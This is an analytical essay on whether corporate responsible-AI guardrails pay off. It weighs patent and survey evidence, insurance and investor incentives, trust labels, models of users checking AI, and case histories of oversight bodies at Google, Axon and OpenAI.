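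Companies may work on some risks more than others partly because they mostly guard against losses that they bear themselves. When software overestimates demand for winter coats, the retailer pays for the unsold coats. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, she misses out on a job, while the employer hires someone else and may never learn of the mistake. In the AI Index survey from Stanford HAI, far more organisations were working to reduce inaccuracy than unfairness. This fits the explanation, though others are possible.

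Benefits other than avoided harm can make up a shortfall. In the original example, the firm would install the guardrail willingly if it also brought in more than $1.2 million through extra sales, better products or faster work. Researchers study innovation and performance partly to find out whether such benefits exist.

### Responsible AI and patents

Xiong and colleagues offer the most detailed statistical evidence that guardrails speed up innovation and pay for themselves. They studied large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2011 to 2021. They searched transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for 480 terms connected with responsible AI. They then compared each company's use of these terms in a given year with the patents it filed the following year, across 2,670 firm-years.

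Companies whose executives had mentioned responsible AI filed roughly 96% more patents than otherwise similar companies in the same industry and year (a coefficient of 0.671 on a logarithmic scale). Their patents also received more citations and had a higher estimated market value.

The gap shrank greatly when Xiong and colleagues used entropy balancing, which reweights the sample so that the two groups match on measured characteristics. The coefficient fell to 0.167, or about 18% more patents, and its standard error implies a plausible range of about 1% to 38%. A separate correction for companies selecting themselves into the group gave about 15%. These differences are still sizeable, but the drop suggests that much of the original gap came from which kinds of company talk about responsible AI.

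The measure of attention is also very easy to meet. A company counted as attentive if its executives mentioned the subject once in a year of calls, which 36% of firm-years satisfied. An executive who read out a sentence about trustworthy technology would count the same as one who mentioned a review board that had stopped two launches. More mentions did not significantly predict more patents. Xiong and colleagues also report that consistent attention over several years helps, but they measure consistency by the standard deviation of the number of mentions, which rises when attention fluctuates. Taken at face value, their positive coefficient means that companies with more erratic attention filed more patents.

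Executives' attention to explaining AI decisions or protecting people's autonomy was associated with more patents, while attention to justice, which includes fairness, was associated with fewer, though the result for justice was only weakly significant. Xiong and colleagues suggest that fairness work takes engineers away from research and makes companies more cautious. If so, the guardrail in our hiring example is among those least likely to pay for themselves through innovation.

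The association was also much weaker in high-technology industries (about 15% more patents) than in other industries (about 62% more). Xiong and colleagues think high-technology companies already innovate so much that attention to responsibility adds little. The study is therefore more encouraging for a manufacturer starting to use AI than for a software company.

Even a reliable link with patents would not show that guardrails speed up launches, because a patented invention may never become a product. The study also counted all of a company's patents, whether or not they involved AI. *AI Safety Governance and Corporate Innovation Speed* (Chen, 2026) provides data more closely related to pace. The data cover 1,903 firm-years of Chinese listed companies and track the time since each company's last surge in research spending, but they do not measure how long a product waits for approval.

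### What companies and their advisers report

In the AI Index survey, business leaders reported the effects of their responsible-AI policies. In 2025, 36% said the policies had improved operations, for example through efficiency or lower costs, while 28% reported better business outcomes such as revenue, 29% wider user adoption and 25% fewer incidents. Of the respondents, 19% said they brought products to market faster and 16% said they did so more slowly. At least 65% reported neither, and 20% saw no significant effect from the policies.

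Stanford HAI points out that several of the benefits became more common between 2024 and 2025, partly because more organisations had policies that they could credit with benefits. Among organisations with policies, the share reporting better operations fell from about 42% to 40%, the share reporting greater customer trust stayed at about 34%, and the share reporting fewer incidents rose from about 22% to 28%. Yet the share of all organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both years, and the affected organisations tended to have more incidents in 2025. Wider use of AI could cause that increase in incidents even if the policies worked.

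Consultancies are more confident. BCG surveyed 1,221 people and found that 85% of respondents' organisations were implementing responsible AI but only 25% had fully mature frameworks. It also cites research with MIT Sloan Management Review in which leaders in responsible AI were twice as likely as others to see business benefits from it. That ratio doesn't show how common the benefits were, since it could mean 80% against 40% or 20% against 10%. The comparison may also be biased, because executives who rate their own company's programme as advanced are unlikely to say it achieved nothing.

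PwC, which sells advice on responsible AI, modelled two groups of companies over five years in *How Responsible AI can create measurable value* (2025). One group spent just enough to comply with the rules for its industry, while the other spent an additional 10% of its AI budget on a fuller programme. In the model, the second group had up to half as many harmful incidents, valuations up to 4% higher and revenues up to 3.5% higher.

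These companies were hypothetical, and the simulated results depend on assumptions about incidents and customers. The simulation can't show that real customers behave as assumed. PwC attributes part of the gain to a "trust halo" that raises revenue even when no incident occurs, so the result depends heavily on how the model treats trust. The "up to" figures are the best results among several scenarios, and a board setting a budget would also need to know the typical result.

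Another problem is that a survey may measure the benefits of AI itself rather than those of guardrails. EY, another firm that advises on AI, surveyed 975 executives. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* presents the survey as showing that responsible AI fuels innovation, and reports that 81% of respondents had seen innovation improve. But those respondents were crediting the adoption of AI, so a company with no guardrails could have given the same answer.

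### Good guardrails or good management

Companies with guardrails may do well because they are well run. A capable chief executive hires good engineers, controls costs and sets up an AI review committee. A researcher will then find that the company makes more money than a badly run rival without a committee, even if the committee contributed nothing. Causation may also run the other way, since a company with plenty of new products has more AI to discuss on an earnings call and more money to spend on governing it.

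Xiong and colleagues tried to address both problems. They controlled for size, profitability, research spending and a measure of innovative culture, and they checked whether attention in earlier years predicted later patents. They acknowledge that managers' values, which they could not observe, may still explain part of the association, and that their results "do not by themselves prove" a causal effect. The University of Westminster was less careful in its publicity, *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive* (2026), which announced that such companies "ultimately become more productive", although the study measured patents, not productivity.

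A better test would use a change that managers did not choose. If a government imposes a rule on some companies and not others, researchers can compare how each group's results changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If profits rise by 5% at the companies under the rule and by 3% at the others, the estimated effect is two percentage points, assuming that both groups' profits would have grown at the same rate without the rule.

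*Exploring the impact of responsible AI governance on corporate performance* (2025), published in Technological Forecasting and Social Change, applies this method to responsible AI. It is a quasi-natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control divides the companies into groups. The journal published a formal correction ten days after the article, so anyone relying on the article's estimates should check them against the correction.

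*Government-led CSR effort, innovation, and firm value*, a study from outside AI, examines a Chinese rule that made some listed companies publish reports on their social responsibility. Those companies went on to produce more and better patents than companies that published such reports voluntarily. Good management is a less convincing explanation here, because the companies under the rule had not volunteered. But a duty to publish a report is very different from a committee that can halt a product, and the companies the government selected may have differed from the rest in other ways.

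Most research on responsible AI in companies was not designed to test whether guardrails speed up innovation or pay for themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviews 161 studies based on interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods with practitioners. These methods are useful for learning how reviews work and why staff ignore them, but they are poorly suited to measuring profit. A large company could learn more by randomly assigning its own similar low-risk proposals to a quick or a thorough review, then comparing how long they took to launch and how many it later had to repair or withdraw.

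### The case that review slows companies down

Sceptics can point out that review takes time. Documenting a model leaves engineers less time to improve it, and privacy rules may put useful data out of reach. Xiong and colleagues accept that thorough review can delay launches and discourage the loose exploration that radical inventions sometimes need. BCG concedes that people often see responsible-AI teams as slowing innovation, and that cumbersome oversight reinforces this view. Even the willing developers in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study mostly felt that governance took time away from the product.

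Some guardrails are meant to keep a company from offering certain products, so the claim that guardrails never lose a company business is hard to defend. In 2022 Microsoft restricted access to its emotion-recognition tools on fairness grounds. Xiong and colleagues think this made the company's AI more legitimate but limited what others could build with it. If the tools would have hurt people, the purpose of the restriction was to limit their use, and it makes little sense to expect it to increase innovation too.

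Guardrails also cost small companies more relative to their revenue. Much of the expense, such as writing a policy, hiring a specialist or learning what the law requires, is similar whether a company has a thousand customers or ten million. In the AI Index survey, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue that spends $1 million is spending 0.2%, more than twice the share, on a budget that buys far less.

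Most of the encouraging evidence comes from companies that can easily afford guardrails. Xiong and colleagues studied some of the largest companies in America, and they warn that their findings may not hold for smaller ones, which have fewer specialists and less formal procedures. They also cite research showing that compliance especially burdens AI companies with little capacity for research and development. If every company had to adopt a global bank's controls, the largest might welcome the expense because it would put their smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

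Sorting uses by risk answers part of this objection. A small company with two harmless chatbots doesn't need a bank's committee structure. But a small company whose only product screens job applicants can't use the quick track, and it has no other products to spread the cost over. A proper review may be worthwhile for society and still be more than that company can afford.

### Insurers and investors

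Insurers and investors could strengthen the business case by making weak controls more expensive. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how an insurer could charge more for riskier systems, refuse customers who lack basic safeguards, or exclude certain uses from cover. Cyber insurers already lower premiums for companies with good security and turn away some with bad security. Higher premiums in disaster-prone areas have led commercial property owners to make improvements such as new roofs.

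This works only if the insurer's premium reflects whether the firm has the guardrail. If the firm in the earlier example now bears 60% of the harm, the $3 million guardrail saves it $3.6 million in expected losses when it is uninsured, so it installs the guardrail. If it buys full cover at a premium that ignores its controls, the insurer gets the $3.6 million saving and the firm has no financial reason to spend the $3 million. The incentive returns if the insurer cuts the premium by $3.6 million for firms with the guardrail.

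Tomei and colleagues list several reasons why insurers find AI risks hard to price. Insurers often cannot see how a model reaches its results, and courts have not settled who pays for many kinds of damage. Many companies also build on the same few underlying models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. That makes the risk harder to spread than the risk of house fires, since houses in different cities seldom burn on the same day.

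Even an accurate premium reflects only losses that someone can claim from the firm. If a rejected applicant never discovers that the software was at fault, she makes no claim and the insurer has no reason to charge for her loss. Insurance can make a firm notice its 30% share of a harm, but not the other 70%.

Investors may value a guardrail because they dislike uncertainty. Tomei and colleagues express this with a standard formula, in which the risk-adjusted value of a project is E(X) − λσ(X). E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, or how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. For an investor with a λ of 0.5, a hypothetical project with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $8 million has a risk-adjusted value of $6 million (10 − 0.5 × 8). A guardrail that costs $1 million and halves the standard deviation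 would lower the expected return to $9 million but raise the risk-adjusted value to $7 million, so this investor would want it. Tomei and colleagues add that investors become less averse to risk during periods of excitement about AI, which shrinks this benefit when companies are most eager to launch.

Outside pressure seems modest so far. When BCG asked respondents who mainly held their organisations accountable for their use of AI, 87% named someone internal and 7.5% named external regulators. Investors also need information that many companies don't publish. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, found that disclosure was uneven and that many companies were experimenting with AI faster than they were formalising oversight. Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosures so that investors and insurers can compare companies,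 though they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. The expected return in their formula is the investor's own, so harm to other people lowers it only if someone makes the company pay.

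## Whether guardrails earn trust, and whether the trust is deserved

Companies expect guardrails to make people trust them, and part of the business case, including PwC's "trust halo", depends on this. But customers can trust a company that doesn't deserve it, because trust is other people's attitude towards a company, while trustworthiness depends on how the company behaves.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has written for decades about the difference between being trusted and deserving trust, notably in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*. She thinks we should try to trust only the trustworthy, and she objects to the common view that society needs more trust. Bernard Madoff's investors, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. O'Neill would have us judge people by whether they are competent, honest and reliable at the particular task. By this standard,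 a guardrail does harm if it makes everyone trust a faulty hiring tool or scares people away from a good one.

To place trust well, people need evidence they can judge. O'Neill doubts that publishing more information provides it, because most readers can't sort or assess the information. Her example of better evidence is a shop that lets her return socks without asking questions, which she trusts because it has made itself vulnerable to her.

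### Guardrails as signals

The sock shop's policy persuades because a shop with terrible socks couldn't afford it. Economists call this a signal. In 1973 Michael Spence worked out when signals are informative, using job applicants as his example. A degree can help employers choose even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that weaker applicants would find it too costly to get. Applied to a guardrail, the condition is:

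cost to a trustworthy company < value of being trusted < cost to an untrustworthy company

Suppose that a reputation for careful AI is worth $10 million in sales. A published list of principles costs perhaps $50,000 to write, whether the company is careful or careless, so both kinds publish one and customers can't tell them apart. An inspection is different. Let the fee be $1 million, and suppose the careful company passes as it is, while the careless one would first have to spend $12 million on repairs. The careful company pays $1 million to gain $10 million. The careless one would pay $13 million for the same gain, so it stays away. (If it makes the repairs anyway, customers have no reason to complain.)

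The careless company could lower its cost by choosing a lenient inspector, submitting its best product, or keeping an unfavourable report secret. If its total cost falls to $2 million, both companies will buy the inspection.

Suppose half of all companies are trustworthy. If 90% of trustworthy and untrustworthy companies alike publish principles, reading a company's principles should leave a customer's estimate that it is trustworthy at 50%. If 90% of trustworthy companies and 10% of the others pass an inspection, a pass should raise her estimate to 90%. If steering lets 60% of the untrustworthy ones through, a pass should raise it only to 60%. Most organisations in the AI Index survey already have a responsible-AI policy, so having one does little to distinguish a company from its competitors.

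### How people respond to audits and labels

People seem to give less weight to evidence of trustworthiness when companies can influence it. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, companies gained favour by having their AI audited, but internal audits helped less than external ones.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, compared a wider range of company behaviour. They wrote short descriptions of imaginary AI companies that varied in five respects: attention to society and customer feedback, standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. Each had three possible values, giving 243 possible companies. Every participant rated 40 of them, and the researchers discarded the first 13 ratings as practice. Companies that followed national or international standards earned more trust than those that followed only their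 own. Transparency and attention to society affected trust most, while data quality and reliability had less effect.

That order of priorities is worrying, because whether a hiring tool treats applicants well depends heavily on its data and on how it handles unusual cases. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their purposes. If so, a company could gain more by explaining itself nicely and inviting feedback than by fixing its data.

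Certification labels are meant to help people who can't read an audit report. Like an organic mark on food, a label shows that someone has checked the product against a list of criteria. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing Swiss label for digital services. To get it, a company volunteers for an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

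The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, matched to the Swiss population by age and sex. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, then rated the same systems again as if they carried it. In the high-stakes cases, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the system from 53 to 61. In the low-stakes cases, trust rose by about 7 points and willingness by about 5. These effects are small to medium, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations. They may be overestimates, because people who rate the same system before and after hearing about a label can guess what the researchers hope to find.

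de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some participants and not to others, at random. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. On a seven-point scale, those who saw a label reported about 0.9 points more trust and were 1.1 points more willing to use the system. In the second study, with 232 people, a plain label raised willingness by 2.2 points. A label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

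The third study is a better guide to the general public because its 846 participants came from a panel chosen to resemble the British population, whereas the first two samples were mostly young people recruited through social media and private messages. Average willingness was 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without it, a much smaller gap than in the second study. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the label moved people from slight reluctance to indifference. It raised willingness about as much for choosing songs as for choosing job applicants, which conflicts with the Swiss finding that labels matter more when the stakes are high.

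### Trust without merit

In these British and Swiss experiments, a system could gain trust without being any good. MyJob did not exist, and its labelled and unlabelled versions had the same description, so the label alone produced the extra trust. But De Almeida and colleagues told those who saw the label in the third study that experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission advisory group, so anyone who believed this had a reason to trust MyJob more.

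But participants could not check whether the experts had done their job. A lax certifier could therefore give a bad product the same boost that a strict certifier gives a good one, at least until something goes wrong. Labels can also mislead when no certifier is involved. Scharowski and colleagues point out that some manufacturers put the CE mark, which is their own declaration that goods meet European rules, on goods that don't.

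Even an honest label may lead people to trust qualities that nobody inspected. For example, an applicant might trust a hiring tool's judgement because auditors had approved its data security. Some of the Swiss interviewees noticed that the label gave no measure of accuracy and worried that it would encourage "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" roughly as the label's designers did, but only two shared the designers' understanding of "fair user interaction". In the survey, 81% preferred AI with a label, though only 55% thought the label dealt with their concerns about AI.

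Labels can also lower trust in products that deserve it. De Almeida and colleagues asked their British participants about two systems. People who saw one labelled and one unlabelled system rated the unlabelled one's competence 0.3 points lower than people who saw no labels, and were 0.3 points less willing to use it. Scharowski and colleagues note that a product without a label may have failed an audit or may never have been audited. A small company with a careful product but no money for certification would lose trust along with the careless ones.

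To test whether labels help people trust the right systems, researchers would have to offer people systems that differ in quality. They could build ten hiring tools, five of them faulty, and have a strict certifier label some and a lax certifier label others. They could then see which tools people chose. If people followed both certifiers equally, a label would be no more useful to them than one from the worst certifier in the market.

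### Whom the public wants as overseer

Much therefore depends on who awards the label. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. (The foundation that owns the Swiss label paid 2,500 francs towards the survey, though the researchers say they ran the study independently.) Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification.

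In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about audits of election results. How an audit was conducted, including who conducted it, affected confidence much more than what it found, unless it found exceptionally large errors. If people judge AI audits similarly, an independent auditor who reports moderate faults may leave the public more confident than a company that audits itself and reports none.

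Most Americans favour oversight of the most powerful AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor systems that rival or exceed human abilities, 78% gave a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. The question mentioned safety and gave the government or a non-profit as examples of overseers, which probably made it easier to agree.

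Respondents found it harder to name an overseer. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, they most often answered "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that a respondent distrusted every option. The question was also about running AI, not inspecting the companies that run it.

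For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, while their odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. Just Capital (2026) also found little enthusiasm for industry bodies, even supervised ones. In its August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 11% picked an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress.

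Government regulation isn't an easy answer in the United States, where only 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in a 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Stanford HAI reports that this was the lowest share among the 30 countries surveyed, compared with 54% overall and 81% in Singapore. Wording matters, since a Pew survey the same year found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. Yet when another survey asked Americans about federal regulation of AI, 41% feared it would not go far enough and 27% feared it would go too far. Many Americans apparently want stricter rules even though they don't trust the government to regulate responsibly.

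### When users stop checking

Users who trust a chatbot save effort because they stop checking its answers, but if every user does this, the developer has less reason to get the answers right. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It defines trust as checking less often and studies what happens when users and developers interact repeatedly and people copy whatever seems to work for others.

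Users in the model follow one of five strategies. Some always use the product and never check it, and some never use it. A third group checks every time and stops using the product once it proves unsafe. A fourth starts the same way, but checks only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row. A fifth stops using the product after several unsafe rounds, but checks occasionally to see whether it has improved.

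Developers either make a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 from each round in which someone uses its product. Safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. A match lasts ten rounds, and users who check leave an unsafe developer after the first. The developer's average earnings per round are then:

| | Users who never check | Users who check |
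|---|---|---|
| Safe product | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe product | 3.9 | 0.39 |

The unsafe developer does better if nobody checks, because it loses only 0.1 and saves 0.5, but it is ruined if everybody checks. Assuming that everyone at least tries the product, these figures make unsafe products more profitable once about 89% of users never check. So a minority of 11% or more who do check can protect everyone else.

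The minority of users who check products bear the burden of keeping them safe. When products are safe, users who never check get the same benefit as those who always check, without the effort. People notice that the users who don't check are doing better and copy them, until so few check that unsafe products become profitable. Users who relax after three safe rounds, and then check a quarter of the time, partly solve this problem because they spend less than half the effort of constant checking.

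The outcome depends mainly on the cost of each check. In the simulations, low costs led developers to make safe products. At a cost of 0.5, the population swung between safe and unsafe periods. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and most users eventually abandoned the technology. Safe development survived higher costs when simulated users learned from their own experience instead of copying others, because a few kept trying strategies that involved checking.

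If the penalty is large enough, users don't need to keep checking. With a penalty of 0.6, an unsafe developer would earn 3.4 per round from users who never check, less than the 3.5 it could earn by being safe. When the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, a developer whose users have stopped checking earns more by being unsafe. If unsafe products are still somewhat useful, people may keep using them indefinitely, which Bashir and colleagues consider more worrying than users giving up.

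The model leaves out developers who behave safely until users relax and then become unsafe, because each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout a match. A real company can make that switch with a software update. The model also assumes that users can leave, but the woman whose bank refused her a loan did not choose its software, and an applicant can avoid MyJob only by not applying. In both cases the organisation is the user, and it bears little of the harm that a check would reveal.

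### Checking the checker

Bashir and colleagues treat the penalty as a fixed rule, but someone has to impose it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes the regulator as a third player that can enforce the rules or avoid the effort of doing so. The regulator could be a public agency or a private auditor to which a government has delegated the work.

In the basic version, regulators receive funding of 4 whenever people use AI, and enforcement costs them 0.5. A regulator that enforces the rules keeps 3.5 and an idle one keeps 4, so more regulators become idle. Heavier fines for developers make no difference, because an idle regulator never imposes them.

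Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators that catch unsafe developers. This works for a while, but once developers behave, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they relax and unsafe products return. In the second, users adopt AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. An idle regulator then loses its users and all its funding, so it does better to enforce the rules and keep 3.5. If enforcement costs 5, however, even a regulator with loyal users loses money by doing its job, and the remedy fails. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build up their own ability to assess AI and help the public learn which regulators are effective.

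The second remedy is more realistic than the checking in *Trust or Check?*, because few people can test a hiring tool, but many could learn that a particular certifier passes everything. It requires a public that responds to evidence, since certifiers have no reason to be strict if people trust every label, and regulators have no reason to improve if people will distrust them anyway. The American surveys don't show how much of the distrust is unconditional. Both models describe incentives among hypothetical players, so they explain how trust could undermine safety but don't measure how often it does.

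### Ethics washing and the reply to it

Some critics think companies want misplaced trust from their ethics programmes. They accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In the influential *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that ethics had become the easy option for companies and governments that didn't want binding rules. Because "ethics" can mean almost anything, a company can also choose whichever framework suits it.

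Wagner proposed criteria for telling serious ethics initiatives from the rest, including early involvement of outsiders, independent external oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a clear statement of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law. He also insisted that ethics must not replace fundamental rights. Most of these criteria would require a company to give up some control over its own decisions. That makes them better signals than a list of values, since a company that only wants to appear ethical has the most to lose by accepting them.

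Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, replied to the wider backlash in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She accepts that companies misuse ethics, but objects to critics who conclude that ethics is only public relations, and so adopt the same shallow idea of it as the companies they criticise. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of examining what we ought to do and why, and thinks people need it to judge laws as well as corporate promises. If a regulator replaces a company's ethics board, the regulator still has to decide whether a hiring tool should select equal shares of men and women or equal shares of qualified men and women, and it can decide badly.

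The two positions are compatible. Wagner is mainly concerned with what companies use ethics to avoid, while Bietti defends ethics as a kind of thinking that companies did not invent and cannot discredit by misusing it. But her defence is not a reason to trust any particular company. An ethics team may reason well and still have no influence on what the company sells. A decision that cost the company money, such as Microsoft's restriction of its emotion-recognition tools, would be better evidence, though an outsider would still want to know how much business the company gave up.

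## Who inside a company can stop a launch

Suppose the employer in our hiring example has an ethics reviewer. On Thursday she finds that the tool rejects nearly everyone who has taken parental leave, and recruiters will start using it on Monday. Whether she can stop the launch depends partly on her argument but mostly on her position in the company.

Suppose a reviewer finds a fault in a recruitment tool shortly before launch, using test data the engineers gave her. Without that data, she would have missed it. If she can only give advice, the head of recruitment can ignore it and launch anyway, so she needs the power to block the tool or quick access to someone who has it. With three weeks' notice, the team might have repaired the tool, but a delay this late will embarrass several managers. If one of them decides her pay, she may keep quiet. She also needs a way to reach the board of directors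 without going through the manager who overrules her.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop at a machine learning conference where several groups asked that employees, oversight committees, directors and investors all be able to veto an AI system, and that the veto be final. Few bodies inside companies have anything close to that power, because almost all answer to someone who can overrule them, replace their members or close them down.

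### Four kinds of oversight body

A company's own rules can change the details, but the usual arrangements are:

| Body | What it can do about a launch | Who can overrule it | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council of outside experts | Recommend against it | The managers it advises | Senior management |
| Review office staffed by employees | Delay or refuse it, if company rules allow | A more senior executive | Senior management |
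| Committee of the board of directors | Order managers to stop, if the board has given it that power | The full board | The full board |
| Trust that appoints directors | Replace directors who allow bad launches | The directors, who make the decision on each launch | Whoever can amend its terms, which may include shareholders |

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a few of the technology workers interviewed described a review office with real power. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product the assessment classed as a "sensitive use". These workers mostly liked the system, but the majority of interviewees had no process this formal.

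Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the best-known trust. The company said in 2023 that the trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The trustees influence a launch only through the directors they appoint, because they don't approve products. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

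Funding matters as well as formal powers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, is legally independent of Meta but receives money from it. Wong notes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that this raises doubts about the board's independence and long-term survival. A company could avoid the scandal of closing such a body by letting its budget shrink instead.

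### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an advisory council on AI. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), the council was an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans, and Google hoped it would help the company avoid scandals, staff protests and legal trouble.

Google's announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), gave the council a modest role. Its eight members would meet four times that year, consider subjects such as facial recognition, and provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". They included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who had argued that ethics gives organisations a dual advantage, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The announcement did not mention any right to see a product before launch or any power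 to delay its launch.

According to TechRadar's *Google forms advisory council to keep AI on the straight and narrow*, Google closed its AI advisory council after critics objected to controversial appointments. The company announced the closure on 4 April in a note at the top of its original post, saying that the council could not function as Google wanted "in the current environment". The council lasted nine days, which is too short to judge whether its advice would have been useful, but the closure shows that the company it was meant to advise could shut it down.

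### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, had an AI ethics board with no more formal power than Google's council. But the board lasted for years and helped keep a major feature out of Axon's cameras.

Axon's AI Ethics Board spent its first year studying whether body cameras should recognise faces. A false match could send an armed officer after the wrong person. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that the board found the technology too unreliable for body cameras and was particularly concerned by evidence that it worked less well for some races and genders than for others. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed.

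Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as accepting that the technology "raises serious ethical concerns". Axon kept researching it and did not rule out later use. Cities were already banning face recognition, as the headline suggests, so the board was probably not the only influence on the company. Still, Axon publicly accepted the board's recommendation before putting the feature on the market, even though police forces wanted it. Board members later wrote that they had also influenced other decisions, including Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

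The board had much less success with drones. It spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup (2023). In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The Policing Project explains that the board took this possible benefit seriously and drew up safeguards in case Axon went ahead, such as requiring officers to try to calm the situation first and police forces to get approval from legislators. But most members thought some forces would not enforce the rules.

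On 2 June, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated this use, and its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of them resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledge that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They say that this time the company had also bypassed its commitment to consult them.

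Axon then paused the project. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company said it had intended its announcement to start a conversation. (The article gives the board 13 members; the Policing Project gives it 12.) In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith calls it unfortunate that the members left before the company could address their technical questions. The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote had not, because they were public and embarrassing. But members can apply this pressure only once, and those who left had no say when Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

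Axon has also returned to face recognition, beginning a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025. *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (Edmonton Police Service, 2025) describes the trial as a limited test of feasibility. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argues that the technology has become much more accurate. He promises that a person will check every match and says a different advisory council has contributed its views. His post gives no accuracy figures, overall or by race, although the original board had made equal performance across groups a minimum condition.

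Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of that board, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Smith replied that the trial was early research and not a product launch. The board's advice had kept face recognition off the cameras for six years, a substantial achievement for a body with no veto, but Axon decided when to stop following it.

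### OpenAI's board

In 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had far more formal power than either of these councils. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and no shareholder could vote its members out. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which had lost confidence in his ability to lead (O'Brien, 2023).

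Most of the staff wanted the board to resign instead, according to Search Engine Journal (2023). *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) reports that OpenAI confirmed Altman's return on 29 November, along with a new initial board of three.

The statement did not mention a particular product, so this was not a case of directors trying to block a launch, but it is still relevant to whether they could. Nobody had the legal right to overrule the board, but an AI company is worth little if its researchers leave, and the directors had no way to make them stay. The staff's revolt can also be defended, because the board had made a drastic decision with a brief public explanation and no outside forum had an obvious right to question it. In Bovens's terms, the board could hold the chief executive to account while being barely accountable to anyone itself.

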